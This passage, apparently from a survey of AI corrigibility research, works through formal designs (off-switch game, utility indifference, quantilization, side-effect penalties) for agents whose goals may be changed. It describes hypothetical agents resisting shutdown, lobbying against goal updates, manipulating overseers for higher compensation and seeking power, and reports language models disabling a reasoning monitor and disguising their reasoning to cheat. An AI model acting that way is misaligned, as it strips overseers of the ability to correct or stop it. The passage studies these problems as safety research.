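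None of these cases contradicts the first premise of Omohundro's argument. The nuclear power and the paperclip maker judge the change by the preferences they have before it, and those preferences favour changing. The fifth premise fails, because an agent serves its old goal better by adopting a new one when others would punish the old goal or reward the new one. Such an agent accepts changes that serve its present goals and resists those that don't. This gives overseers some influence while they can see an AI's goals and switch it off, and much less once they can't.

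### Preferences measured in language models

Researchers have also tried to measure whether existing AI systems object to having their preferences changed. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, studied 18 open-source and 5 proprietary language models, GPT-4o among them. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They then showed the models two at a time, asked which they would prefer, and varied the order to cancel out any habit of picking the first. From the answers they estimated an average utility *μ* and a variance *σ*² for every outcome. To predict a choice between *x* and *y*, they divided the gap between the two averages by the combined spread,

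$$z = (\mu_x - \mu_y)\,/\,(\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2)^{1/2},$$

and used the normal distribution to convert *z* into the probability that the model prefers *x*. If two outcomes have average utilities 1 apart and variances of 0.5 each, the model should pick the better one about 84% of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues tested models' attitudes to preference change by describing futures in which a model's preference between two outcomes had reversed. They defined the severity of a reversal as the original difference in utility between the two outcomes, and estimated the utility of each future by having the model compare it with other outcomes. The "corrigibility score" is the correlation between severity and utility. Suppose three reversals have severities of 1, 3 and 5. If a model gives them utilities of 2, 1 and 0, the score is −1, the lowest possible, because the stronger the original preference,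 the lower the utility of reversing it. If the model gives them utilities of 1, 0 and 1, the score is 0.

Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models scored lower on willingness to accept big reversals of their preferences. They add that this doesn't show models actively resisting changes to their values. The models they tested date from February 2025 or earlier, and the trend may not hold for the much stronger models of late 2026.

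Some of the trend may come from the way the score works. Larger models also gave more consistent answers. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Random answers pull any correlation towards zero, so a small model that disliked severe reversals just as much could get a higher score because its answers were noisier. The score also doesn't measure how much a model dislikes reversals overall. A model that gave the three reversals in the example utilities of −10, −11 and −10 would score 0, the same as the model that didn't mind them.

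A low score doesn't show why a model dislikes a reversal. The model might reason, as Omohundro expected, that a future version with other preferences would bring about worse outcomes. It might have learned from human writing that people hate the thought of losing their values. Or it might judge that a future in which it prefers famine to plenty sounds bad, as most people would want an AI to do. The test also isn't specifically about correction, since a model could dislike an unexplained reversal and still accept a change that its developers made for a good reason.

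Mazeika and colleagues offer some evidence that the measured utilities are connected to other choices. When they asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest measured utility more than 60% of the time. These are still answers to questions, so they don't show whether a model would act to protect its goals. To test that, researchers would have to give a model a task, let it find evidence that someone is about to change its goals, and see whether it tries to prevent the change.

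## AI designs that let their goals be revised

Developers who give an AI the wrong goal will want to replace that goal, but an AI that judges the future by its present goal has a reason to stop them. An AI is corrigible if it lets its overseers correct it, change its goals or shut it down, without trying to make them do so. Researchers have tried to design corrigible agents by altering how an agent evaluates a coming change to its goal.

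### What a corrigible agent must do

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, studied a small version of the problem, in which an agent has a normal goal and a button that is supposed to make it shut down. They set five conditions:

1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent this.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or get anyone else to press it.
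4. It builds other agents, including its own successors, only if they obey the button too.
5. Otherwise it pursues its normal goal.

The third condition matters because an agent that wants to shut down but can't reach the button might do something alarming to make people press it.

The simplest idea is to give shutting down a fixed utility. Suppose the agent expects a utility of 10 from its normal goal. If shutting down is worth 4, the agent will try to stop people from pressing the shutdown button, and if shutting down is worth 15, the agent will try to get someone to press it. A value of exactly 10 removes both incentives, but only until the agent's prospects change. If the agent wins a lottery and now expects more than 10 from its normal goal, it will try to prevent shutdown.

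Penalties for deceiving people or blocking the shutdown button don't help much either. An agent that expects to gain from misleading its programmers will look for ways to influence them that the penalty doesn't cover. Soares and colleagues compare adding such penalties to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread. They would rather build an agent that has no incentive to deceive people or block the button in the first place.

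### A fixed goal that the agent has to learn

One approach gives the agent a fixed goal that it doesn't fully know. In the off-switch game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017, a robot's goal is to satisfy a person's preferences, but it is uncertain what they are. It can take an action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide whether to switch the robot off.

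Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that the action is worth 10 to the person and a 40% chance that it's worth −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching off is worth 0. If the person knows what they want, they'll allow the action only when it's good, so letting them decide is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot leaves the switch alone because it can learn about its own goal from the person's decision.

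But the person may make mistakes. If they decide wrongly with probability *e*, whether or not the action is good, deferring is worth 6 − 10*e*, which is better than acting only if *e* is below 0.4. With these payoffs, a robot that thinks the action is probably good defers only if the person is less likely to be wrong than the robot is. A robot that is 99% sure the action is good will therefore override anyone who errs more than 1% of the time.

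The robot therefore defers less as it learns more. AI safety researchers call the end of this process fully updated deference. When an agent has learned everything it can about what people want, a request to stop no longer changes its estimate, so it treats the request as a mistake. This is a problem if the developers made an error in telling it what to learn. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent told to maximise people's inner satisfaction. It may be unsure whether opiates or stimulants work better, and will learn this from people's reactions. But it will resist anyone who tries to switch it off to stop it drugging people, because it was never uncertain whether satisfaction was the right aim.

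Even before it has learned everything, the agent may have a better option than deferring. The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Aggregating Utilities for Corrigible AI [Feedback Draft]*, mentions an objection from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares worked, that the agent could prevent people from stopping it and keep observing them. If the person in the example errs 10% of the time, deferring is worth 5. If the robot could disable the switch, study the person until it knew what they wanted and then decide for itself, it would get 6, minus any loss from the study itself. It will prefer this whenever that loss is below 1.

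An agent that learns its values by asking can also avoid questions whose answers it won't like. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) describes an agent that thinks it equally likely that it should bake cakes or kill people. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it has worked out that its programmers will say "cake" if it asks. Asking is worth 1, because it will then bake one cake and know that this is right. Not asking is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, because it will remain undecided and choose the three deaths, which have the higher expected value. It therefore kills three people without asking.

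Armstrong's remedy is a rule that the agent's actions must not change how confident it expects to become in any value, given any fact about the world. An agent that knows what answer it would get must therefore already believe that answer. He didn't know how to build such an agent in general, so he turned to a cruder method.

### Compensating the agent for the change

An indifference method adjusts an agent's utilities so that it gains nothing by causing or preventing a change to its goals. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) describes an AI in one room and a person in another who is ready to blow up the AI if it turns against humanity. A clever AI would take control of the detonator first, but it would have no reason to if it valued being blown up exactly as much as continuing to run.

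His 2015 version covers a change from any utility function *u* to any other, *v*. Apart from constants left over from earlier changes, the agent's utility after the change is

$$U = v - E(v \mid u \to v) + E(u \mid u \to u).$$

The first expectation is how well the agent expects to do by its new goal. The second is how well it would have done by its old goal if the change had failed. Armstrong adds a random device with a tiny chance of blocking the signal that changes the goal, so that the second expectation is well defined.

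Suppose an AI expects to make 100 more paperclips if it keeps its goal, or 40 staples if its developers give it a new one, with each item worth 1 unit of utility. After the change, its expected utility is 40 − 40 + 100 = 100, the same as if it had kept its old goal. If the new goal made each staple worth 10, the total would be 400 − 400 + 100, still 100. The AI therefore has no reason to want a new goal that assigns higher values, or to resist one that assigns lower values. Once the change has happened, the added constants can't affect any choice, so the AI makes staples.

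Armstrong's blog post *Proper value learning through indifference* explains the idea with charities. Suppose you give £10 a day to one charity, and someone wants you to switch to another that you think does a tenth as much good per pound. If they give £9 a day to your original charity, you lose nothing by switching. The post's first formula similarly compensates the agent for whatever it would lose by the standards of its old goal. This fails if the new goal is the old one with 10 subtracted from every score. The agent would behave as before, so it would get no compensation, but its score would be 10 points lower. The corrected formula subtracts the expected score under the new goal instead.

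Armstrong proves that, until the change, the agent acts as if its goal will stay the same. Suppose it can make 10 paperclips today or 12 next week, and its developers will change its goal to staples before then. It waits, and then never makes any paperclips. A naive chooser would do the same because it overlooks the change. This agent knows the change is coming, but it waits because its compensation depends on how many paperclips it would have made if its goal had stayed the same.

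### The coin and the mechanical arm

Soares and colleagues, with Armstrong among them, found two serious flaws in a version of this method. Their version sets the compensation when the agent acts, based on how well that action would turn out if nobody pressed the shutdown button. If *U<sub>N</sub>* is the normal utility function and *U<sub>S</sub>* the one for shutting down, the agent gets this added to its score after a press:

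$$f(a) = E(U_N \mid \text{no press};\, a) - E(U_S \mid \text{press};\, a)$$

Every action then has the same expected value whether or not someone presses the button, so the agent compares actions only by how well they do when nobody presses it.

Suppose the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches, it expects 5. But it could build an arm that presses the button on tails. The button would then stay unpressed only on heads, so the normal goal would yield 10 whenever the button wasn't pressed. The formula gives the agent the same 10 on tails, so it builds the arm. An agent that couldn't reach its button could plan to do something destructive whenever it was unlucky, so that people would press the button for it. Causing the press in this way violates the third condition.

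The other flaw concerns the fourth condition. Suppose the agent is writing software to control heavy construction machinery. It could add code that makes the machines stop when someone presses the button, but adding it would take a little time. Because the agent ignores what happens after a press, it leaves the code out to save that time, however much harm the machines might do by running on.

### Holtman's repair

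In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2020) has the agent calculate its compensation when someone presses the button, based on the situation at that point. This removes the reason to build the arm. If the coin has already landed tails, the agent would gain nothing more under its normal goal, so the compensation is 0 and the agent expects 5 with or without the arm.

Holtman also treats the agent's reward function as part of the world, so the agent can lose or alter it. Soares and colleagues had modelled the function as something no event could change, which gave their agent no reason to protect it. In Holtman's model, the agent usually tries to preserve the whole function, including the instructions for what to do after the button is pressed.

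He tested the design on a simulated car factory that runs for 25 steps. At first the agent gets a reward of 2 for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car. After the sixth step, people decide they no longer want petrol cars and press a button, which changes the reward for a petrol car to −2. The agent can delay the press by lobbying, but a step spent lobbying produces nine petrol cars instead of ten. Without compensation, the agent lobbied in every simulation where lobbying had any effect. With compensation, it built petrol cars for six steps, never lobbied, and switched to electric cars after the press.

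The compensated agent still made strange decisions. In one run, it stopped production just before the press so it could build extra capacity for petrol cars, which it never used. In another, it wouldn't give up a single car to protect the equipment for making electric cars, which then broke. Holtman fixed the second fault by adding a large penalty if the agent lets equipment it will need after a press fall below a minimum standard.

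Other agents that it builds remain a problem. The penalty gives the agent a reason to include a stop function in a second petrol-car line, but not in an engine factory, because the new goal penalises petrol cars and not engines. Holtman expects, plausibly but without proof, that an agent in an uncertain world will usually want to be able to redirect its helpers.

The compensation formula also subtracts, among other things, what an agent with only the new goal would achieve, and the real agent can manipulate this amount. In one simulation, the agent can build a device that would wreck electric-car production if it detected an agent with only the new goal. The real agent has a different reward function, so the device never goes off, but building it lowers the amount subtracted. The agent builds it, then lobbies for an earlier button press to collect the higher compensation. Holtman devised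 a more complicated formula to prevent this.

Holtman's second paper, *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020), extends the method to goals that people update repeatedly, and describes another problem of this kind. Suppose people will sabotage the petrol line if the agent keeps making petrol cars for three steps after an update. The real agent obeys the update, so the sabotage never happens. But its compensation is based on an imagined future in which it ignores the update and sabotage reduces the number of cars it makes. Delaying the update would also delay the imagined sabotage, so an agent with moderate lobbying power lobbies for delay. A more powerful agent doesn't, because in the imagined future it could hold off the saboteurs by itself.

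### The Corrigibility Transformation

Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, starts by giving the agent a free and reliable way to refuse updates, and then removes its reason to use it. The method has four steps:

1. With every action, the agent also chooses whether to accept or refuse any update that arrives. Since refusing is free, it has no reason to spend anything on blocking updates in other ways.
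2. The agent stops planning for future rewards and picks each action for its immediate reward alone. That reward is a prediction of how well the action would serve the original goal in the long run.
3. The prediction always assumes that the agent refuses updates, even when it accepts them.
4. The agent gets a small bonus for choosing to accept.

In symbols, if *Q<sub>G</sub>*(*s*, *a*, refuse) is the predicted long-run value, by the original goal *G*, of taking action *a* in state *s* while refusing updates, the new reward is

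$$R_C(s,a) = Q_G(s,a,\text{refuse}) + \delta \cdot [\text{the agent accepts}],$$

where *δ* is the bonus.

Suppose a robot gets 10 for reaching a target, but its path crosses a tile with a 50% chance of triggering a request to shut down. It can first detour to a switch that disables the tile, but the detour lowers the value of reaching the target to 9. With a bonus of 0.5, its options are worth the following.

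| Option | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Go directly, refuse requests | 10 | 10 |
| Go directly, accept requests | 5 | 10.5 |
| Disable the tile, refuse requests | 9 | 9 |
| Disable the tile, accept requests | 9 | 9.5 |

Under its original goal, the robot should go directly and refuse any request to shut down. If its designers only removed the option to refuse, it would disable the tile. Under the transformed goal, it goes directly and accepts any request. It gets the bonus for being willing to shut down, whether or not a request comes, so it has no reason to trigger one.

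Hudson proves that this works for almost any goal, and that the agent performs no worse by the original goal's standard before the first request arrives. The proof assumes that the original goal doesn't value keeping itself for its own sake. The performance result also assumes that the world responds to the agent's actions, not its goals, which fails when other people can inspect those goals. Hudson thinks such inspection would probably help the transformed agent, because people would be more willing to cooperate with it. More worryingly, an agent that could disable the update channel without losing anything would have no reason not to, so developers have to make sure that interfering with the channel always leaves the agent worse off.

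The method can also cover new agents by adding a heavy penalty for creating any that aren't corrigible. But developers then have to specify which actions create such agents, and Hudson assumes that they can.

Hudson first tested the method on small neural networks in a grid with two shutdown tiles that each triggered 90% of the time. The agents were supposed to disable one tile, which stood for an unauthorised signal, and obey the other. When both tiles were active, agents with the transformed goal accepted the authorised shutdown in 89% of runs, about as often as the tile triggered. No other design did so in more than 10%. Agents that couldn't refuse disabled the authorised tile in 62.5% of runs. In another test, agents picked fruit and could receive an update to their goal. A large reward for being updated worked nearly as well as the transformation in this test, though those agents sometimes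 passed up a fruit beside them to look for an update.

The third experiment used the language models Kimi-K2.5, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5-Turbo. Hudson gave them programming tasks that they could pass only by cheating, and told them that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it detected that they meant to cheat. When the prompt mentioned that they could disable the monitor, they did so 73% of the time. When the prompt also described the transformed version of their goal, the rate fell to 1%. The share of cases in which they tried to disguise their reasoning fell from 17% to 0.1%.

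This is stronger evidence than a survey of preferences that models will act to avoid being stopped, although they were protecting their success on a task, not their values. It is weaker evidence for the transformation. Hudson changed only the prompt, which described a goal that favours leaving the monitor alone, so the models may just have been following instructions. They also kept cheating about 92% of the time, which is consistent with the theory because a corrigible agent with a bad goal still pursues it until someone intervenes.

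### Comparing equal lifespans, and ranking objectives

Elliott Thornley proposes agents that compare two possible histories only if they are equally long. Suppose an agent will run for one day or two, depending on when someone presses its shutdown button. If it leaves the button alone, it makes 10 paperclips in a one-day history and 20 in a two-day history. If it works to delay the press, it makes 9 or 19. Delaying is worse for either length, so the agent won't do so, even if this would make the two-day history almost certain. It has no view on whether two days are better than one, just as Rosa might have no view on whether Lisbon is better than Porto.

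Hudson objects that this can make agents perform worse, and that they may give far too much weight to a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command. Thornley's proposal also seems to fit shutdown better than a change of goal. An agent that makes paperclips may run just as long whether or not its developers switch its goal to making staples, so it could compare the two histories and prefer the one with more paperclips.

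Aran Nayebi's 2025 proposal gives an agent several objectives in strict order. It must first defer to its overseers, then preserve their access to the off switch, then tell the truth, then limit its side effects. Its task comes last, and no success at the task can make up for a failure higher on the list. A construction machine, for example, would not compromise its stop function to save a little time. But a strict ranking has to avoid a problem that Soares and colleagues had already raised. They warned against telling an agent to preserve its shutdown behaviour no matter what, because it might use enormous resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

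### Counting the next goal

In a draft, Goldstein applies Pettigrew's weighted average of present and future utilities to an AI. In his example, the AI has made 500 paperclips, each worth 1 to it. It will make 500 more if it keeps its goal, or 500 staples if it switches to a goal that values each staple at 10.

| Option | By the present goal | By the goal it will have next | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
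| Keep the paperclip goal | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Switch to staples | 500 | 5,000 | 2,750 |

An agent that uses only its current goal refuses to switch goals, because it would lose 500 paperclips. An agent that gives the current and new goals equal weight lets its developers make the change.

Unfortunately, the AI also wants the change whether or not its developers do. The switch raises its score by 1,750, so it would accept any smaller loss to bring the switch about, including losses from deceiving the people who control its goals. The new goal needn't involve staples. A goal that valued each paperclip at 10 would do just as well, and one that valued each at 100 would be better still. Goldstein calls this reward hacking.

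The same AI would refuse an ordinary correction. If the new goal valued each staple at 1, switching would average 500 and keeping the old goal would average 1,000. With equal weights, the AI accepts the staples goal only if it values a staple at more than 3. Goldstein recognises this, and suggests that developers start their AIs with "dull" utility functions so that later ones can assign higher values. But an AI's cooperation then depends on the size of the numbers its developers choose, even though their size doesn't affect what the AI does once it has the new goal.

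Goldstein's first remedy is to give less weight to goals with inflated utilities, much as Pettigrew gives less weight to selves unlike the present one. If *w* is the weight on the present goal, the AI is indifferent to the switch when

$$500w + 5000(1-w) = 1000,$$

which gives *w* = 4000/4500 = 8/9. With a smaller *w*, it seeks the switch, and with a larger one, it resists. If the new goal valued the staples at 50,000 in total, *w* would have to be 49,000/49,500, or about 0.99. A general preference for similar selves isn't enough, because the weight has to be exactly right for every possible new goal.

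At that point the average serves the same purpose as Armstrong's compensation, but less well. Goldstein says he took the idea from indifference methods. If the staples are worth 500 in total under the new goal, switching is worth 500 under both goals, and no average of the two can reach 1,000. Armstrong's formula adds the missing amount. The weights also need recalculating whenever the AI's prospects change. If the AI found a way to make 600 staples after the switch, the old weight of 8/9 would give switching a value of about 1,111, and the AI would start seeking the change again.

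Goldstein thinks his approach has an advantage over indifference methods because it covers every change of goal, while they need a separate adjustment for each one. The 2015 shutdown design does need separate adjustments, but a commenter pointed out that later indifference methods allow repeated changes. Armstrong's formula already covered a change between any two goals.

His other remedy is to penalise effort. The AI judges easy actions by the average and difficult ones by its present goal alone. Accepting an offer from its developers is easy, so the AI values doing so at 2,750 and agrees. Tricking them into making the offer takes a lot of computation, so the AI values that at 500 at most and makes paperclips instead.

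This remedy keeps the AI willing to accept changes, but it relies on manipulation being hard. Goldstein admits that an AI might use many small, easy nudges, and he suggests limiting the total effort in a sequence of actions. He also argues that the penalty discourages looking for loopholes, since that takes effort too. This reasoning would hold for a clumsy AI, but a very capable one might need only a well-chosen sentence to manipulate someone, which takes no more computation than an honest one. Goldstein told a commenter that his ideas for measuring effort were still sketchy.

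*Shutdown seeking AI* (2024), a later paper, proposes instead giving the AI the goal of being shut down. The paper acknowledges that such an AI has an incentive to manipulate people into shutting it down. But an AI that can reach its own off switch will just use it, which is much better than manipulating people into giving it a goal worth ten times as much.

### What each agent would do about the switch

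Suppose the developers of the paperclip AI announce that they will soon switch its goal to staples. An agent that cares only about its present goal would give up as many as 500 paperclips to prevent the switch. An indifferent agent would give up nothing to prevent it or speed it up. An agent that gives equal weight to its present and next goals would give up as many as 1,750 paperclips to make sure it happened. An agent trying to learn what people want would treat the announcement as evidence that they want staples, and would cooperate unless it thought it already knew better.

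The learner fits the assumption of fixed preferences, because its goal is always to give people what they want. An indifferent agent's working goal changes according to a fixed formula, but the agent plans as though the goal won't change. Only Goldstein's agent decides what to do now using the standards of a goal it doesn't yet have. Goldstein agreed, in reply to a comment, that even this agent can be described as maximising a single, more complicated utility function, the aggregate.

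Goldstein's agent gives weight to the goal it would have after a correction. It can therefore welcome correction whatever goal it started with, so its developers don't first have to teach it what people want. But it welcomes correction because it expects to score higher afterwards, which also gives it an incentive to manipulate its developers. Weights that remove this incentive leave the agent indifferent to correction.

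Indifference therefore looks like the better basis for a corrigible agent, although it leaves people with more to do. Armstrong noted in 2015 that an indifferent AI might dismantle its off switch if it needed the materials, and Holtman's agent let equipment break even though it would soon need it. Developers can guard against some of this neglect by protecting the switch themselves and making it hard to dismantle. They would find it much harder to guard against an AI that tried to influence which goal they gave it.

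## Mild optimization under expected goal change

A corrigible AI with a badly chosen goal can still do a lot of damage before anyone corrects it, depending partly on how hard it pursues the goal. Mild optimization means pursuing a goal well enough without searching for the most extreme way to achieve it. Designers can try to produce it by limiting the agent's search. An agent might also optimize mildly because it expects its goal to change, which gives it some reason not to sacrifice everything to its current one.

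### Why the best-scoring plan can be a bad one

Developers can rarely write down everything they want, so they give an AI a measure that roughly tracks it. Among ordinary plans, a higher score usually means a better result, but the plan with the very highest score often exploits a gap between the measure and what the developers meant. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) gives several examples. An AI playing a boat-racing game circled to hit the same bonus repeatedly and never finished the race. Simulated creatures meant to evolve to walk fast grew large legs and fell over.

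One alternative is satisficing, an idea from the economist Herbert Simon. A satisficer accepts any option whose expected utility reaches some threshold. If the threshold is 50 paperclips, it accepts a plan that makes 60. But the threshold doesn't rule out extreme plans, so the satisficer would also accept making a billion paperclips or building a second AI that makes as many as it can.

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a more careful rule called quantilization. The designers choose a trusted probability distribution over actions, such as how likely a person would be to take each one. The agent ranks these actions by expected utility, keeps the best fraction *q* of the distribution, and picks an action from it at random.

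Let *D(a)* be the trusted probability of an action and *Q(a)* the probability that the quantilizer takes it. For actions inside the best fraction, *Q(a)* = *D(a)*/*q*, because dividing by *q* makes their probabilities add up to 1. An action on the boundary may get less than this, and all lower-ranked actions get 0. So *Q(a)* is never more than *D(a)*/*q*. If every action has a hidden cost *c(a)* that is zero or more, multiplying by the cost and adding up gives

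$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,c(a).$$

With *q* = 0.1, the expected cost is at most ten times that of the trusted distribution. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a post announcing Taylor's work, mentions an AI that trades shares without regard to whether it crashes the market. Suppose one in 100,000 of the strategies human traders would choose causes a crash, and a crash costs $1 billion. If the strategies that cause crashes also make the most money, the results are as follows.

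| Agent | Chance of a crash | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Copies human traders | 1 in 100,000 | $10,000 |
| Quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 | 1 in 10,000 | $100,000 |
| Quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 | 1 in 1,000 | $1 million |
| Maximiser | certain | $1 billion |

The designers don't need to know which strategies cause crashes. The bound also limits how often a quantilizer resists correction. If people in its position would block a change of goal one time in 1,000, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 would block it at most one time in 100.

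The guarantee can fail if costs can be negative. Suppose the best-scoring tenth of actions each cost 9, and all the others bring an unmeasured benefit of 1. The trusted distribution then has an average cost of 0.1 × 9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0, but a quantilizer that picks only from the top tenth has an average cost of 9. Carey proves that when hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, copying the trusted distribution gives the best guarantee.

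Repetition also weakens the bound. If the agent quantilizes separately at each of ten steps with *q* = 0.1, a disastrous sequence of actions can become 10<sup>10</sup> times as likely, which makes the bound useless. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to long sequences of decisions, under assumptions about how costs arise.

Carey tested quantilizers on three games, training them on human play. In all three, they beat agents trained to maximise the flawed measure, but they clearly beat plain imitation in only one and did somewhat worse in the other two. These modest results suggest that a quantilizer's performance is limited by the behaviour it starts from.

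### Keeping later tasks possible

A quantilizer's goal stays the same throughout. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, instead have the agent allow for another task after the present one. A robot that breaks a vase while carrying a box across a room can't later put flowers in it. Their future-tasks method therefore gives the agent an extra reward for leaving later tasks achievable. Apart from a factor for timing, the reward in situation *s* is

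$$r_{\text{later}}(s) = \beta \sum_i F(i)\,V_i(s), \qquad V_i(s) = E\big[\gamma^{N_i(s)}\big].$$

Here *F(i)* is the probability that the later task will be *i*, and *N<sub>i</sub>(s)* is the number of steps the agent would need to complete it from state *s*. Because *γ* is slightly below 1, tasks that take longer add less and impossible tasks add nothing. The weight *β* sets how much later tasks matter. Krakovna and colleagues treated every state, reachable or not, as an equally likely goal, and set *β* as high as they could without stopping the agent from finishing its present task.

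This reward has an unwanted effect. Suppose a conveyor belt is carrying sushi to a person who will eat it. After that, no later task can involve the sushi, so the agent takes it off the belt. To prevent this, Krakovna and colleagues compare the agent's situation with a baseline, which is what would have happened if it had done nothing. When chance plays no part, each later task then counts as

$$\min\big(\gamma^{\,n},\, \gamma^{\,n'}\big),$$

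where *n* is the number of steps from the agent's situation and *n′* the number from the baseline. Left alone, the sushi gets eaten and the second term is 0, so the agent gains nothing by taking it.

They tested the method in small grid worlds. The table shows the average number of unwanted acts per run.

| Extra reward | Takes the sushi | Breaks the vase | Jams a box in a corner | Jams boxes, out of two |
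|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| For being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| For later tasks, without a baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| For later tasks, with a baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Rewarding the agent for being able to return to the start fails when the task makes that impossible, because the agent has then lost the reward anyway and has no reason to avoid further damage. The future-tasks reward still distinguishes breaking an egg for an omelette from setting fire to the kitchen. A version that estimated the rewards with a neural network was less reliable. With three boxes, it jammed about one per run, while an agent with no extra reward jammed all three.

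### Penalising any change in ability

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, penalise an agent for changing how well it could achieve other goals. In slightly simplified form, the agent's reward for action *a* is

$$R(s,a) - \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|.$$

*R* is the agent's ordinary reward, *Q<sub>i</sub>* measures how well it could achieve the *i*th of *n* other goals after an action, ∅ is doing nothing, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. The other goals can be random. In the grid worlds, five were enough, presumably because damage to the surroundings hinders many goals at once.

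Penalising an agent for gains in ability, as well as losses, can discourage it from disabling its off switch. If the agent will be shut down unless it disables the switch, doing so increases its ability to achieve nearly every goal, so a penalty on losses alone wouldn't discourage it. In the experiments, an agent penalised only for losses disabled the switch, while one that was also penalised for gains and could predict effects several steps ahead did not.

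The two research groups disagree about the baseline. Turner and colleagues compare each action with doing nothing at that moment. If the comparison were instead with a world in which the agent never acted, they argue, an agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt might put it back afterwards, because the vase would have broken in that world. Krakovna and colleagues prefer that comparison, and reply with the example of a robot that opens the door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. Once the door is open, doing nothing leads to a broken vase, so Turner and colleagues' baseline gives the robot no reason to close it.

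*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested the penalty in a much larger game with changing patterns of cells. The paper used only one other goal, generated without any information about which patterns mattered. On a task in which new cells appeared at random, the agent earned 111% of an ordinary agent's reward with 39% of the side effects. On an easier version without the random cells, it again earned more reward than the ordinary agent, with 28% of the side effects. On a third task it had 63% of the side effects but earned less reward, and when the penalty was too strong it stopped moving.

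More recent work mostly uses these ideas within other projects. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (presented in January 2026), Aran Nayebi adapts the penalty to agents that can't observe everything and makes it the fourth of his five ranked objectives. He suggests including a measure of whether the agent's own objectives are unchanged, so that altering them counts as a side effect. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) applies the concern about side effects to language models that use tools, and trains them on actions they must not take. None of its trained models learned to ask the user when a request could refer to more than one contact.

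### The same formula as a measure of power

An agent that doesn't know its next goal has a reason to keep its options open and to acquire more of them. Money, energy and computing power are useful for making staples, thumbtacks or almost anything else. In *Anticipatory Planning* (2023), a robot estimates how its actions will affect later tasks it doesn't yet know. It puts a block where it won't be in the way, and it can use the same estimates to arrange its workspace before any task arrives. These preparations are harmless, but a more powerful agent might prepare by taking control of a power station.

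The similarity is exact in the mathematics. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) examines theorems by Turner and others that treat power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. As a first approximation, the power an agent has in situation *s* is

$$\text{Power}(s) = E_R\big[V_R^{*}(s)\big],$$

the best value it could achieve from there, averaged over the goals *R* it might have. Apart from the weight, this is the future-tasks reward without a baseline. Kreps's formula for flexibility has the same shape. So an agent that maximises this reward is, in this sense, maximising its power, and taking the sushi is a small instance of that.

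Milder ways of choosing don't automatically remove the problem. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) describes a Pac-Man who dies if he goes left and can reach either a cherry or an apple if he goes right. The utilities 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these three outcomes in six ways. Death is best in two of them, so a maximiser goes right in the other four. A satisficer that picks at random among outcomes worth at least 3 also survives two thirds of the time, averaged over the six assignments. The paper proves similar results for quantilizers.

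But an agent that picks one of the three outcomes at random also survives two thirds of the time. The result reflects how many outcomes lie in each direction, and needn't involve any drive for power. The theorem about quantilizers also assumes that the trusted distribution is uniform, giving every option the same probability. A quantilizer based on people who rarely seize power avoids seizing it because its distribution isn't uniform. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) adds that an action can give an agent more power and still be less likely to be the best one.

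In these theorems, the agent knows its goals but the people watching it don't. An agent that is uncertain about its own next goal has a more direct motive to seek power, since it can expect to gain from whatever is useful for many goals. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) argues that even an AI scientist driven purely by curiosity could seek power to reduce its uncertainty and keep its options open. That argument assumes unlimited computing power. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) notes that real agents will rarely, if ever, face a choice in which one option gives more power by the paper's strictest definitions. Still, an option can be worth taking if it is better on average across the agent's possible goals, even if it isn't better for every one of them.

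### One expectation, different choices

Suppose the paperclip AI has one day left with its current goal. Tomorrow its developers will tell it to make either staples or pins, and it thinks these are equally likely. It shares a workshop and wire with people who have their own work to do. If it does nothing today, it will be able to make 10 of either product tomorrow. It can scrap the staple machine for extra wire, work normally, or spend part of the day locking away everyone's wire for its own use.

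| Option | Paperclips today | AI's output tomorrow, if staples / if pins | People's average output tomorrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrap the machine | 12 | 0 / 10 | 5 |
| Work normally | 10 | 10 / 10 | 10 |
| Take the wire | 8 | 20 / 20 | 0 |

The AI's beliefs about tomorrow are the same throughout, but its choice depends on what else it counts besides today's paperclips.

| What it adds to today's paperclips | Scrap the machine | Work normally | Take the wire |
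|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | **12** | 10 | 8 |
| Its average output tomorrow | 17 | 20 | **28** |
| The same, but no more for each product than if it had done nothing | 17 | **20** | 18 |
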